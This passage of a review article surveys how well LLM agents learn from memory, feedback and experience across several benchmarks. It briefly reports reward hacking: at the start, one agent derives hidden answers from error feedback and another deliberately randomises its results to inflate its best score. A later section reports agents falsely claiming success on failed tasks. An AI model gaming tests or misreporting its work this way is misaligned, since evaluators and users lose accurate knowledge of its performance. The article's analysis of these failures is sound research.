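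An agent can also use detailed feedback to exploit the test rather than solve the problem. While developing a task on fluid flow, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent work out the hidden answers from the errors reported for more than 400 submissions. Submitting a table of those answers earned it a perfect score of 1.000, while the best real physics model scored 0.165. In an early version of the NetHack task, another agent deliberately made its results more random because only its best score would count. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, and its average was 484. The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks, but in *EdgeBench* the same judge still guides an agent and sets its final score, with no separate test of whether the finished work holds up elsewhere.

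### Practice at a board game

A game that starts over each time gives a cleaner test of knowledge, because the player cannot keep any unfinished work. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research organization Epoch AI, an agent plays the opening part of a little-known board game ten times. It can carry forward only its notes and the summaries of its earlier context. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of its last two playthroughs.

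To measure the effect of practice, Epoch AI also tests agents that get only two playthroughs and must aim for the highest possible score from the start. As with the agents that practice, the better of the two scores counts. Both groups benefit equally from this selection, so a difference between them should come mainly from the eight practice games.

In July 2026, practice either made no measurable difference or lowered the score. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two to three more. Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better notes. It also found that giving agents 18 playthroughs instead of ten had little effect.

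Models might learn more with a better memory system. An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI decided against this because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted. The test also uses the same game throughout, so even the October gains were on a single problem.

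### Longer contexts and newer models

A longer context lets an agent keep more of its history word for word. Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context limit of either 200,000 or one million tokens. With the longer context, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. If the benefit came mainly from remembering a long history, it should have grown as the history did, but it shrank slightly. The longer context may instead have helped the agent handle large amounts of material from the start.

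Context length also affects the comparison between models. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 had the longer context, and the other four models had about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Its final lead of 2.9 points over GPT-5.5 is smaller than its gain from the longer context on the 42 tasks.

Longer contexts do not always help. In the board game, Opus 4.8 scored 3.4 percentage points higher when the harness summarized its context at 250,000 tokens than when the harness did so only once the context was nearly full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher with earlier summaries, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

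*EdgeBench* also reports that "learning speed" doubles about every three months. To measure it, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which different models scored similarly on their first attempts, averaging about 7 points out of 100, and recorded how many points each model gained in two hours. The models came out between September 2025 and May 2026, according to the project's website (ByteDance Seed, *EdgeBench*, 2026). From GPT-5-Codex in September to GPT-5.5 in April, the two-hour gain grew about eightfold.

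This growth came from replacing one model with another, so it is not evidence that a frozen model learns faster as its memory grows. Newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so they weren't just submitting more often. But a model that is better at programming or science will make more progress in two hours, even if its first attempt scores no higher. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the restart test for each model, so the result doesn't separate better learning from greater skill. The doubling cannot continue for long on this scale, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

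### Four kinds of feedback

Most tasks in *EdgeBench* come with detailed feedback. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of feedback on shorter problems. They gave eight models up to 20 rounds on each problem. In each round, the model read the problem, all its earlier answers and any feedback on them, then answered again.

The simplest condition had no feedback, so the model could only reconsider its earlier answers. In the second, a model, usually the one that had written the answer, commented on each attempt. In the third, used for programming problems, the model received the results of running its code on public tests. In the fourth, the model was told whether its answer was correct. Tu and colleagues describe this last kind of feedback as often unrealistic and use it to estimate the most that feedback could achieve.

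The table gives average scores across models, in percent. The last column uses test results for the two programming benchmarks and correctness marks for the others. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, which carry notes from one problem to the next, are included for comparison.

| Benchmark | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | 20 rounds, no feedback | 20 rounds, self-feedback | 20 rounds, marks or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
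| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 73.3 | 72.0 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 89.1 |
| OmniMath (200) | 48.6 | 50.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 79.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (175) | 63.6 | 66.9 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| LiveBench code (128) | 68.6 | 69.4 | 60.2 | 69.9 | 75.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 79.6 | 76.6 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 99.5 |
| EvaLearn (648) | 42.7 | 42.5 | 44.9 | 51.7 | 57.1 |

Tu and colleagues report overall averages of 66.8% without feedback, 71.0% with self-feedback and 79.3% with marks or tests, compared with 62.7% for Dynamic Cheatsheet and 64.0% for ACE. The individual benchmark scores average 71.4% for self-feedback and 63.0% for ACE, but these differences are too small to matter.

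On average, going over the same problem repeatedly did better than using notes from other problems, even without feedback, but the two approaches used different amounts of compute. In a separate comparison on AIME 2025, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which uses notes from other problems, scored 74.7% with about 11,000 tokens, while repeated rounds without feedback scored 74.1% with about 107,000. Repeated rounds with self-feedback used about as many tokens as those without and scored 83.8%. The results do not show which approach would do better with equal compute.

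Summarizing the history of attempts at a single problem seems to lose useful information. Tu and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet use Dynamic Cheatsheet to condense its earlier attempts at a problem. It scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 51.6% on the LiveBench programming problems with the condensed notes, compared with 60.0% and 57.8% with the full history and self-feedback. SimpleMem, another memory system, also lowered both scores, though by less.

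### The best of 20 rounds

Tu and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy on the whole benchmark after each of the 20 rounds and reported the highest figure, which is the one in the table. A user would not know in advance which round would score highest, and choosing it afterward raises the score even if the model has learned nothing.

The effect can be large on a small test. A model might always solve 18 of 30 problems, never solve four, and have an even chance on each of the other eight. It would solve 22 on average, or 73%. If it took the test 20 times without learning anything, its best result would average about 24.5, or 82%. On a 648-problem test with the same mix of difficulty, the best of 20 results would be only about two percentage points above the average.

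This example probably overstates the problem, because the rounds were not independent. A model that sees its earlier answers will often repeat them, so its score varies less from round to round. The condition without feedback also ran for 20 rounds and was scored on its best one, so the gain from self-feedback is more trustworthy than any single score in the table. The nearly seven-point gain on EvaLearn is the most convincing, since that benchmark is large enough for most of the random variation to average out. The gain of 4.4 points on AIME 2025 amounts to little more than one problem.

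Feedback can still affect how much reporting the best round raises a model's score. If comments make the model change its answers more often, its scores will vary more, and its best round will be further above its average. Reporting the score after a fixed number of rounds would avoid this. The best round can come early. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's best score with self-feedback on AIME 2025 came in round 6, and none of the next 14 rounds beat it.

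Correctness marks also raise the score because a model told that its answer is correct only has to repeat it to keep the problem solved. Its score after 20 rounds should be close to oracle@20, which can be high without any learning. Tu and colleagues did not include the relevant comparison, which would be 20 independent attempts with the same marks.

The score of 99.5% on GPQA Diamond is the least informative because the questions are multiple choice, and a model told whether each answer is right can find the correct one by elimination. Without this benchmark, the averages are 64.1% with no feedback, 69.4% with self-feedback and 75.2% with marks or tests. The ranking does not change, and the gain of marks or tests over no feedback falls only from 12.5 points to 11.1.

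Most of the improvement came early. When Tu and colleagues extended the experiment to 50 rounds for three smaller models, the first 20 rounds added 16.7 points on AIME 2025 and 21.2 on OmniMath, while the next 30 added 2.2 and 3.5. These gains are in the best score so far, which can never fall, so some of the later gain may be chance.

### Misleading feedback and starting ability

If models improve by using the content of feedback, false feedback should hurt them. Tu and colleagues told two models either that every answer was correct or that every answer was incorrect, regardless of what the models had written. The table gives the best score from 20 rounds, in percent.

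| Feedback | GPT-5 mini, AIME 2025 | o4-mini, AIME 2025 | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Always "correct" | 90.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 |

The content of the feedback clearly mattered for o4-mini on AIME 2025. Constant praise lowered its score by nearly 18 points, perhaps because the praise didn't prompt it to check its first answer. But GPT-5 mini did almost as well with false feedback as with its own. Tu and colleagues see this as a sign that stronger models are robust. It also suggests that GPT-5 mini's own comments added little, and that most of its score came from its initial ability, the additional rounds and the selection of the best round. Zhao and colleagues found something similar for stored lessons in their placebo tests.

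The ability of the model giving the feedback matters too. On AIME 2025, GPT-5 mini reached 94.4% with comments from the stronger GPT-5, slightly more than the 93.0% it reached with correctness marks. On the harder OmniMath, GPT-5 reached 74.5% with comments from GPT-5 mini and 82.8% with correctness marks. A model that often fails to solve a problem cannot reliably judge other answers to it.

Tu and colleagues also asked whether better models improve more. They measured improvement from self-feedback as the share of initial errors that the model removed:

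$$\Delta = \frac{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{start}}}{1 - S_{\text{start}}}$$

By this measure, a rise from 50% to 75% equals a rise from 90% to 95%, because each removes half the errors. On the two programming benchmarks, models with higher starting scores removed a much larger share of their errors, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.83. On the mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2025 and OmniMath, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.24. With only eight models, correlations that small could easily be chance, so the relationship is well supported only for programming. Even there, a stronger model does not necessarily gain more percentage points, since it has fewer errors to remove.

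### From written comments to numerical rewards

Earlier research gave little reason to expect self-feedback to work. Models often could not tell whether their own reasoning was correct, and asking them to check it could make their answers worse. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati in which models' written checks contained so many false claims that performance collapsed over successive corrections.

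That finding no longer holds in general. The 2025 models that Tu and colleagues tested improved with self-feedback on all six benchmarks. But self-feedback lowered most models' scores on BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions require information that the models did not learn in training. Rereading an answer will not supply that information, though it often lets a model find a mistake in a calculation.

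Song, Moeini and colleagues used numerical rewards instead of written comments. Their method imitates reinforcement learning, which normally changes a system's weights so that it takes actions that earn higher rewards. Here the weights stay fixed, and the harness puts all the model's earlier attempts at a problem into its context, each with its rewards. The model's instructions alternate between rounds: in one it must try something completely different, and in the next it must use the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward.

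The experiment used 100 Game of 24 puzzles and GPT-4.1, which had to write out each step of the arithmetic. GPT-4.1 also supplied the rewards. After each step, it rated the chance of still reaching 24 with the remaining numbers as 0 for impossible, 1 for likely or 3 for sure. With this method, the model solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 tries. It solved 49% with 50 independent tries, 47% when it commented on its own answers and 44% with Reflexion.

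In all these figures, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 50 tries succeeds, so the extra tries alone cannot explain the lead over independent attempts. The instruction to try something different could explain some of it, because independent attempts often repeat the same mistake. When Song, Moeini and colleagues kept that instruction but removed the rewards, the model did significantly worse. It also did worse when every reward was zero or when it saw only its last three attempts. The model therefore seems to have used both the rewards and the longer history.

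The method also worked with rewards from outside the model. ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, awards points for completing parts of a task. GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88 out of 100 with reward-guided prompting, compared with 83 when it commented on its own attempts and 75 with independent attempts. Rereading every earlier attempt is expensive, but with a large enough budget, the method still did better than the alternatives at the same dollar cost.

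In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 with reward-guided prompting needed up to 50 tries on each puzzle and began the next one with no record of what it had learned. Learning did transfer between puzzles with Dynamic Cheatsheet, because GPT-4o saved a program that worked on one puzzle after another.

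## Independent tests of memory systems

Memory systems usually help less in tests by independent researchers than in tests by their designers. In several independent tests, the model did no better with the memory system than without it, and in some it did worse. Models still learned from experience in many of these tests, but they often learned as much from an unedited record of their past work as from notes about it.

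### Six streams with something to discover

In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench, which is separate from the similarly named CL-bench and from *Continual Learning Exam*. The problems in ordinary benchmarks have little in common, so experience with one helps little on the next. Continual Learning Bench instead has six streams of problems, each built around a pattern that a model should not know from its training and has to discover.

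| Stream | Problems | What a system can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those now silent | Reporting the right channels |
| Bug fixing | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | Fixing the bug in few steps |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets on a fictional disease | Which factors affect survival | Accurate survival estimates |
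| Database questions | 40 questions | What the cryptically named tables and columns contain | A correct answer after few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | How each opponent plays | Chips won |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years at a fictional furniture retailer | Growth rates and the effect of prices | Accurate forecasts |

Conditions change during the streams. After 20 questions, the database moves to a new layout that makes some earlier knowledge wrong. The poker opponent changes four times, and two opponents come back later.

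### Gain as a share of what was possible

Chips and forecast accuracy have different scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide each gain over the stateless baseline by the largest gain the system could have made:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average scores with and without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. The denominator is the system's headroom.

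For example, the coding harness Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored a total of 22.05 on the 40 database questions with experience and 8.20 without it. The averages are 0.551 and 0.205, and the maximum is 1, so the normalized gain is

$$\frac{0.551 - 0.205}{1 - 0.205} \approx 0.436$$

The system captured 43.6% of its headroom. Even a perfect learner could not capture all of it, because a score of 1 requires answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question about an unknown database.

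### Full history against dedicated memories

The table gives the normalized gain, averaged over the six streams, and the cost of running all six once. A "full history" system keeps everything from earlier problems in its context. The notepad is a set of notes that the model itself writes and updates. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. Claude Code and Codex each keep one long conversation and summarize it as it grows.

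| Model | System | Normalized gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.3 |
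| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.2 |

The best system had no dedicated memory and captured about a quarter of its headroom. Full history also beat most of the dedicated memories on the same model, although Mem0 tied with it on GPT-5.4 and the notepad did slightly better on Gemini 3.1 Pro. ACE, the playbook of separately edited entries, cost more than three times as much as full history and gained less than half as much.

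Much of the best system's average comes from one stream, sales forecasts. Based on the raw scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history has a normalized gain of 71% on sales forecasts, between 23% and 25% on databases, radio monitoring and bug fixing, 7% on disease studies and 3% on poker. Without the sales forecasts, its average would be about 16%.

ACE's results show why subtracting the baseline matters. On bug fixing, ACE had the highest total score of any system, 11.6 out of 19, but it scored 10.0 with its experience erased, a gain of 1.6 points. Mem0 scored 11.1 and gained nearly twice as much. On radio monitoring, ACE gained almost nothing over 90 scans, although listing the channels it had already seen would have helped. ACE may be better suited to storing general strategies than to keeping a running record of facts, or its settings may have been wrong for this task.

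Small differences in gain are also unreliable. Most systems ran five times with experience but only once without it. Any error in that single run carries over into the gain, but the published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In poker, GPT-5.4 without experience won between 64.5 and 141.9 big blinds (the game's standard bet), depending on the harness. Chance probably explains part of that range.

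### Keeping old knowledge and taking in new

Asawa and colleagues also split the normalized gain into two parts, which they call stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change in conditions, when the system has only its earlier experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the remaining problems, when the system has some experience of the new conditions. They weight each part by its share of the problems, so the two add up to the total gain.

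The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept old knowledge best but was slower to take in new knowledge. Full history and Claude Code adapted quickly to new conditions. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full history, gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change, so nearly all their improvement came from repeated experience with the same conditions. Some old knowledge no longer applies after a change, so a weak result at that point is not always a fault.

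In one sales run, the model overreacted to the latest result instead of using its whole record. It decided that it had overestimated New York's demand for a bed frame, so it forecast about 228 sales a year for five years. After the next result, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 sales to 580.

In the disease studies, the model had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The fifteenth dataset lacked the information that defined 28 of these groups. Earlier datasets had included that information, but the model treated the 28 groups as part of a different study and gave them all the same estimates.

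The tested models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may learn better, as some did in Epoch AI's board game.

### Full history on a long stream

No stream in Continual Learning Bench has more than 120 problems, and most are much shorter. To see what happens over a longer stream, Bajaj (2026), in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, asked two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, 174 questions about one database of Formula 1 results. Each model answered the questions once in a single continuing conversation and at least once with a new conversation for every question.

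| | Luna, new conversations | Luna, full history | Terra, new conversations | Terra, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 174 | 65–67 | 74 | 63 | 87 |
| Queries per question, last 40 | 4.6–5.6 | 0.95 | 3.85 | 1.08 |
| Total cost | $4.47–4.55 | $9.92 | $3.63 | $11.10 |

Full history nearly eliminated the exploratory queries, but the total cost doubled for Luna and tripled for Terra. By the last question, the context had grown from a few thousand tokens to about 95,000 for Luna and 103,000 for Terra.

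The cost of keeping the full history rises because the model rereads it for every new question. If each of *n* questions adds *c* tokens, the model rereads about $cn^2/2$ tokens in total, so doubling the length of the stream quadruples the rereading. Early in the stream, full history was cheaper than starting afresh because providers charge less for text that a model has recently read. By the last 40 questions with Luna, it cost three times as much.

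Bajaj also had the harness summarize the conversation whenever it passed 25,000 tokens. This kept the context short and the number of queries low, but the total cost rose further, to $12.73 for Luna and $14.21 for Terra. Writing the summaries took extra model calls, and each new summary meant losing the discount on text the model had already processed.

Bajaj argues that short tests understate learning, because full history saved more queries at the end of the stream than at the start. In one comparison, Luna saved 2.7 queries per question over the first 40 questions and 4.6 over the last 40, but most of that increase came from the baseline needing more queries on the later questions. With full history, Luna was close to one query per question by the second question, so it learned little more about exploring the database after that, though the savings lasted. The evidence is limited to one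 database, one order of questions and one full-history run per model.

### Repeating the web experiments

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (August 2026), Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce tested two of the best-known memory systems for web agents. Agent Workflow Memory stores templates for sequences of actions, and ReasoningBank stores general strategies. They ran each system three times on WebArena, on VisualWebArena, a more visual version of WebArena, and on SCUBA, a set of tasks in business software. They then repeated the first two benchmarks with the tasks in two random orders.

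The model was GPT-5-mini. ReasoningBank normally has a model judge whether an attempt succeeded, but here both systems received the true result, which should have helped them. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Benchmark and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, usual order | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
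| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, usual order | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| SCUBA, usual order | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

In the usual order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena. A statistical test gave *p* = 0.23, which means that if the memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 23% of the time. With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and *p* was 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effects were larger on some types of task. ReasoningBank raised success on shopping tasks from 45.8% to 52.8% but lowered it on tasks that involve several websites from 34.0% to 27.8%.

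ReasoningBank reported much larger gains and a score of 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini scored 55.3% on the same tasks with a better harness and no memory, so changing the model and harness achieved at least as much as the memory did.

Ye and colleagues suggest that these memories help weaker agents more. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 49.0% on all 812 tasks without memory and 51.0% with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank's designers had found a gain of seven points with the same model, from a starting score that was only slightly lower. The agent's strength therefore cannot fully explain the smaller gain, and the better harness and the extra tasks may have mattered too.

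A third kind of memory, in which a model inspects each attempt and then edits a collection of files, did no better. On a set of office tasks, it lowered the success rate from 24.5% to 22.3% for one model and from 30.5% to 29.7% for another. The best result came from Synapse, an older and simpler method that shows the agent records of similar past attempts. On SCUBA it scored 33.2%, above ReasoningBank and 3.5 points higher than no memory. This is consistent with Continual Learning Bench, where full history did well, and with the puzzle experiments, where original solutions were more useful than notes about them.

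### More variation between runs

Memory also made the results vary more between runs. Across the 12 groups of tasks in the three benchmarks, the standard deviation increased in 17 of the 24 comparisons between a memory system and no memory. On the GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

Some increase is to be expected because, with memory, a lucky success on one task can change the notes, which then affect many later tasks.

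But three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and the pattern was weaker for other models. With ReasoningBank, variation increased in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence that single runs are unreliable is stronger than the evidence that memory always makes them less reliable. On one group of tasks, the best and worst runs of GPT-OSS-120B with ReasoningBank were 13 points apart.

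### The hidden order of the tasks

Shuffling the WebArena tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points into a loss of about 4.5. The tasks usually run in order of their identification numbers, and in much of the benchmark the early ones are easier. On some sites, the success rate of the agent without memory starts at about 75% and later falls below 40%. Ye and colleagues think the benchmark's creators probably wrote simple tasks first. An agent working in that order can therefore fill its memory with sound lessons before it reaches the hard tasks.

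A company's requests would not arrive in such a convenient order. ArcMemo includes some measures to avoid order effects, but web agents are usually tested in a single run with one fixed order.

Task order does not have the same effect in every test. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better with shuffled tasks than with the usual order. Shuffling can change the difficulty of the early tasks, but it also separates similar tasks that were next to each other. A bad order might explain why a memory fails to help, but a memory can only do worse than no memory if something in its notes misleads the model.

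### Lessons that do not apply

Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's notes and found several that were plausible but useless or harmful. Many contained advice to use an API, an interface for programs to communicate with a site, although the agent could only use a browser. Others contained advice to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so an agent that followed it could wait until its time ran out.

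The agent learned one bad lesson that it reused across map tasks. When the map site failed to load a route, the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe, and then adjusted for roads being longer. In one task, it had to determine whether a university was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport. The estimate led to the correct answer, "yes", so the agent saved the method and used it on later tasks. It retrieved the formula more often in runs where it had saved it early.

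Faulty marking produced bad lessons too. One question was how much a customer had spent on a certain day. The agent correctly answered "$0.00", but the checking program expected "0" and marked it wrong. The agent then wrote a note to itself to look for purchases under other accounts.

Ye and colleagues tried to repair ReasoningBank by giving the model more information when it wrote notes: the marking criteria, a report of which clicks and entries had failed, and an instruction not to recommend actions the agent could not take. With all three changes, the score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. In both orders, the agent still did worse than it did without memory. They calculate that the changes recovered 31% of the loss, and they do not know what caused the rest.

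### When the tools change

A lesson can also be correct when the model writes it but wrong by the time the model uses it. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with a small calendar, task list and mail client. Each program had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If the agent used the old name after the change, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants.

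Six models successfully completed a task, then tried a similar one on either the same version or the other. A third group of attempts had no earlier task. In the most revealing condition, the documentation was incomplete. For example, it might give priorities as 1 to 4 without explaining whether 1 or 4 is the highest.

| Earlier experience | Success on the final task |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| From the current version | 100% |
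| From before the change | 23% |

Agents without experience had to guess, and their guesses were often right. Agents with outdated experience confidently repeated what had worked before.

With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded 88–100% of the time, depending on the type of change, but those with outdated experience still succeeded only 26–49% of the time. Some of the latter failed even when the description of the tool in their context listed the new field. Experienced agents had mostly stopped checking, and at most 6% searched the documentation before making their first change. They also failed to notice their mistakes, reporting in 347 of 348 failed runs that they had completed the task.

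With complete documentation, more experience with outdated tasks lowered the success rate from 46% after one task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

Xu, Yin and colleagues also compared ways of storing the experience. The final task in these tests referred to information from the earlier task, such as the members of a review panel, so agents without memory almost always failed.

| Where the experience was stored | Success, up to date | Success, outdated |
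|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% |
| Program and notes | 91% | 61% |

Performance fell with every form of memory, but it fell less with notes than with the full conversation. Outdated memory was still far better than none here because it contained the facts that the task required. Outdated experience does more harm than good only when the agent could have completed the task without it.

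Simple warnings helped little; with complete documentation, announcing that the service had changed raised the success rate only from 46% to 50%. Adding an instruction to the request to read the documentation raised it to 99%, but the same instruction had almost no effect when the documentation was incomplete. The most dependable remedy was to make the agent check what the program had saved. This raised the success rate to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but it took two to three times as many model calls as the task needed when the agent's experience was up to date.

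One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its results without being told to. When the documentation was complete and the tool description matched the current version, it recovered from outdated experience every time, while MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded in only 5% of runs. The damage therefore depends on both the model's memory and whether it checks its results. The experiment used small programs with one silent change each, so the results indicate how badly agents handle such a change but not how often they would encounter one.

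### Harmless tasks and less trustworthy behavior

The tests described so far measure whether a system completes its tasks. A memory system that selects lessons only by success might also keep unsafe or unreliable shortcuts. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in agents that built their memories from harmless tasks in science, mathematics, programming and tool use. The only feedback after each task was whether the agent's answer was correct, and this feedback was always accurate.

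The researchers froze the memory at intervals and gave the agent a separate test of safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses with ReasoningBank, first with an empty memory and then with the finished one.

| Tasks | Qwen3-32B, empty | Qwen3-32B, finished | GPT-5.2, empty | GPT-5.2, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 80.2 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
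| Mathematics | 55.0 | 50.7 | 69.0 | 67.3 |
| Tool use | 77.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| Programming | 46.2 | 39.5 | 84.6 | 84.4 |

All eight scores fell, but most changes were small. GPT-5.2's drop of nearly 18 points on tool use is the clearest sign of harm. Other memory systems had mixed effects. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, for example, both models' science scores rose by more than six points.

The prompts that come with a memory system can matter more than its contents. On science tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 60.7% on its own and 81.3% with ReasoningBank's prompts and an empty memory. Its score with ReasoningBank later declined slightly but stayed well above 60.7%.

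TAME, the system that Cheng and colleagues propose, attaches a warning about possible risks to each memory entry. It also estimates how useful each entry is and updates the estimate $Q$ after every use:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.2\,c\,(r - Q)$$

$r$ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and $c$ is a model's judgment, between 0 and 1, of how much the entry affected the result. Every entry starts with a value of 0.5. If the model judges the entry fully responsible for the first result, the value rises to 0.6 after a success or falls to 0.4 after a failure.

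With TAME, GPT-5.2's trustworthiness score on tool use fell only from 76.2% to 72.8%. The score also fell slightly in several other cases, and in a separate test on science questions, removing the warnings lowered it by less than one point. Adding a safety filter to ReasoningBank, which is a simpler method, prevented any decline in GPT-5.2's tool-use score. Cheng and colleagues designed both the benchmark and TAME, so other researchers still need to test whether TAME works.

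### What a better design could fix

If a change to the memory system reduces a failure, that failure is probably a fault of current designs. One example is the advice to use an API in a browser-only task, which the model could have avoided with a better description of the agent's tools.

In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested their own system on the database stream from Continual Learning Bench. After each question, a second model writes notes for later use. In the new version, this model can also run queries on the live database to check a note before saving it. The table gives averages over five runs with GPT-5.4.

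| System | Correct answers | Queries per question | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39% | 8.8 | 3.14 million |
| Full history | 61% | 3.0 | 5.42 million |
| Unchecked notes | 70% | 5.6 | 2.13 million |
| Checked notes | 73% | 4.7 | 1.69 million |

In this test, both kinds of notes produced more correct answers than full history and used less than half as many input tokens. The weak results of dedicated memories in Continual Learning Bench therefore do not show that notes are inherently worse than full history. The difference between checked and unchecked notes is too small to be reliable, and the token counts exclude writing and checking the notes.

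The notes show how checking can help. One unchecked note warned that a certain average was wrong and gave the correct answer, but did not explain how to find it. A checked note on the same subject explained which tables to combine and which rows to include. After the database changed, an unchecked note still recommended a table by its old name, while a checked note had the new name.

Some problems would affect any memory system. An agent cannot tell from a record of the past whether the world has since changed, so it must either check or risk being wrong. Even a checked note can be outdated the next day. Incorrect feedback will mislead any system that trusts it, whether the system stores notes or changes its weights. Because early results influence later behavior, some of the extra variation between runs is unavoidable, although good designs can limit it by removing bad lessons quickly.

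Storage and computation are another problem that no design can entirely avoid. A system that keeps everything has more to store and search as it gains experience, and one that uses its full history also has more to reread. Keeping only part of that experience requires deciding what to discard before knowing which problems will come next.

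## Memory compared with changing the weights

A model that stores experience in its weights does not have to reread that experience before every new problem, and training can teach a model things that no memory could. But in the most direct comparison so far, a small model improved much more from keeping records of past attempts than from updates to its weights, and using both was only slightly better than using the records alone.

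### The limit set by fixed weights

A model with weights θ gives the answer *y* with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$, given the context *c*. Memory changes *c*, while training changes θ. With memory alone, a model can therefore produce only behavior that its fixed weights allow in some context, but training can extend that range.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied this limit with small networks that predict coin flips. They trained the networks on coins with every possible bias. A well-trained network of this kind approximates Bayesian reasoning, which weighs each possible source τ of the data by how well it explains the context:

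$$P(\tau \mid c) \propto P(c \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is how common the source was in training. If $P(\tau)$ is zero, the left side is zero whatever the context contains. Notes can lead an ideal predictor to favor one of the tasks it learned in training, but they can't add a new one.

Suppose the network has to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. If its context starts with 100 flips that include 20 heads, an ideal predictor assigns heads a probability of (20 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.206, which is close to the true 20%. Now suppose each new sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. A context with few heads rules out the second coin, while a balanced context makes the network predict as if the coin were fair. No choice of context can make the predictions optimal, even though the training data included both coins. Genewein and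 colleagues found that changing the weights can solve this problem.

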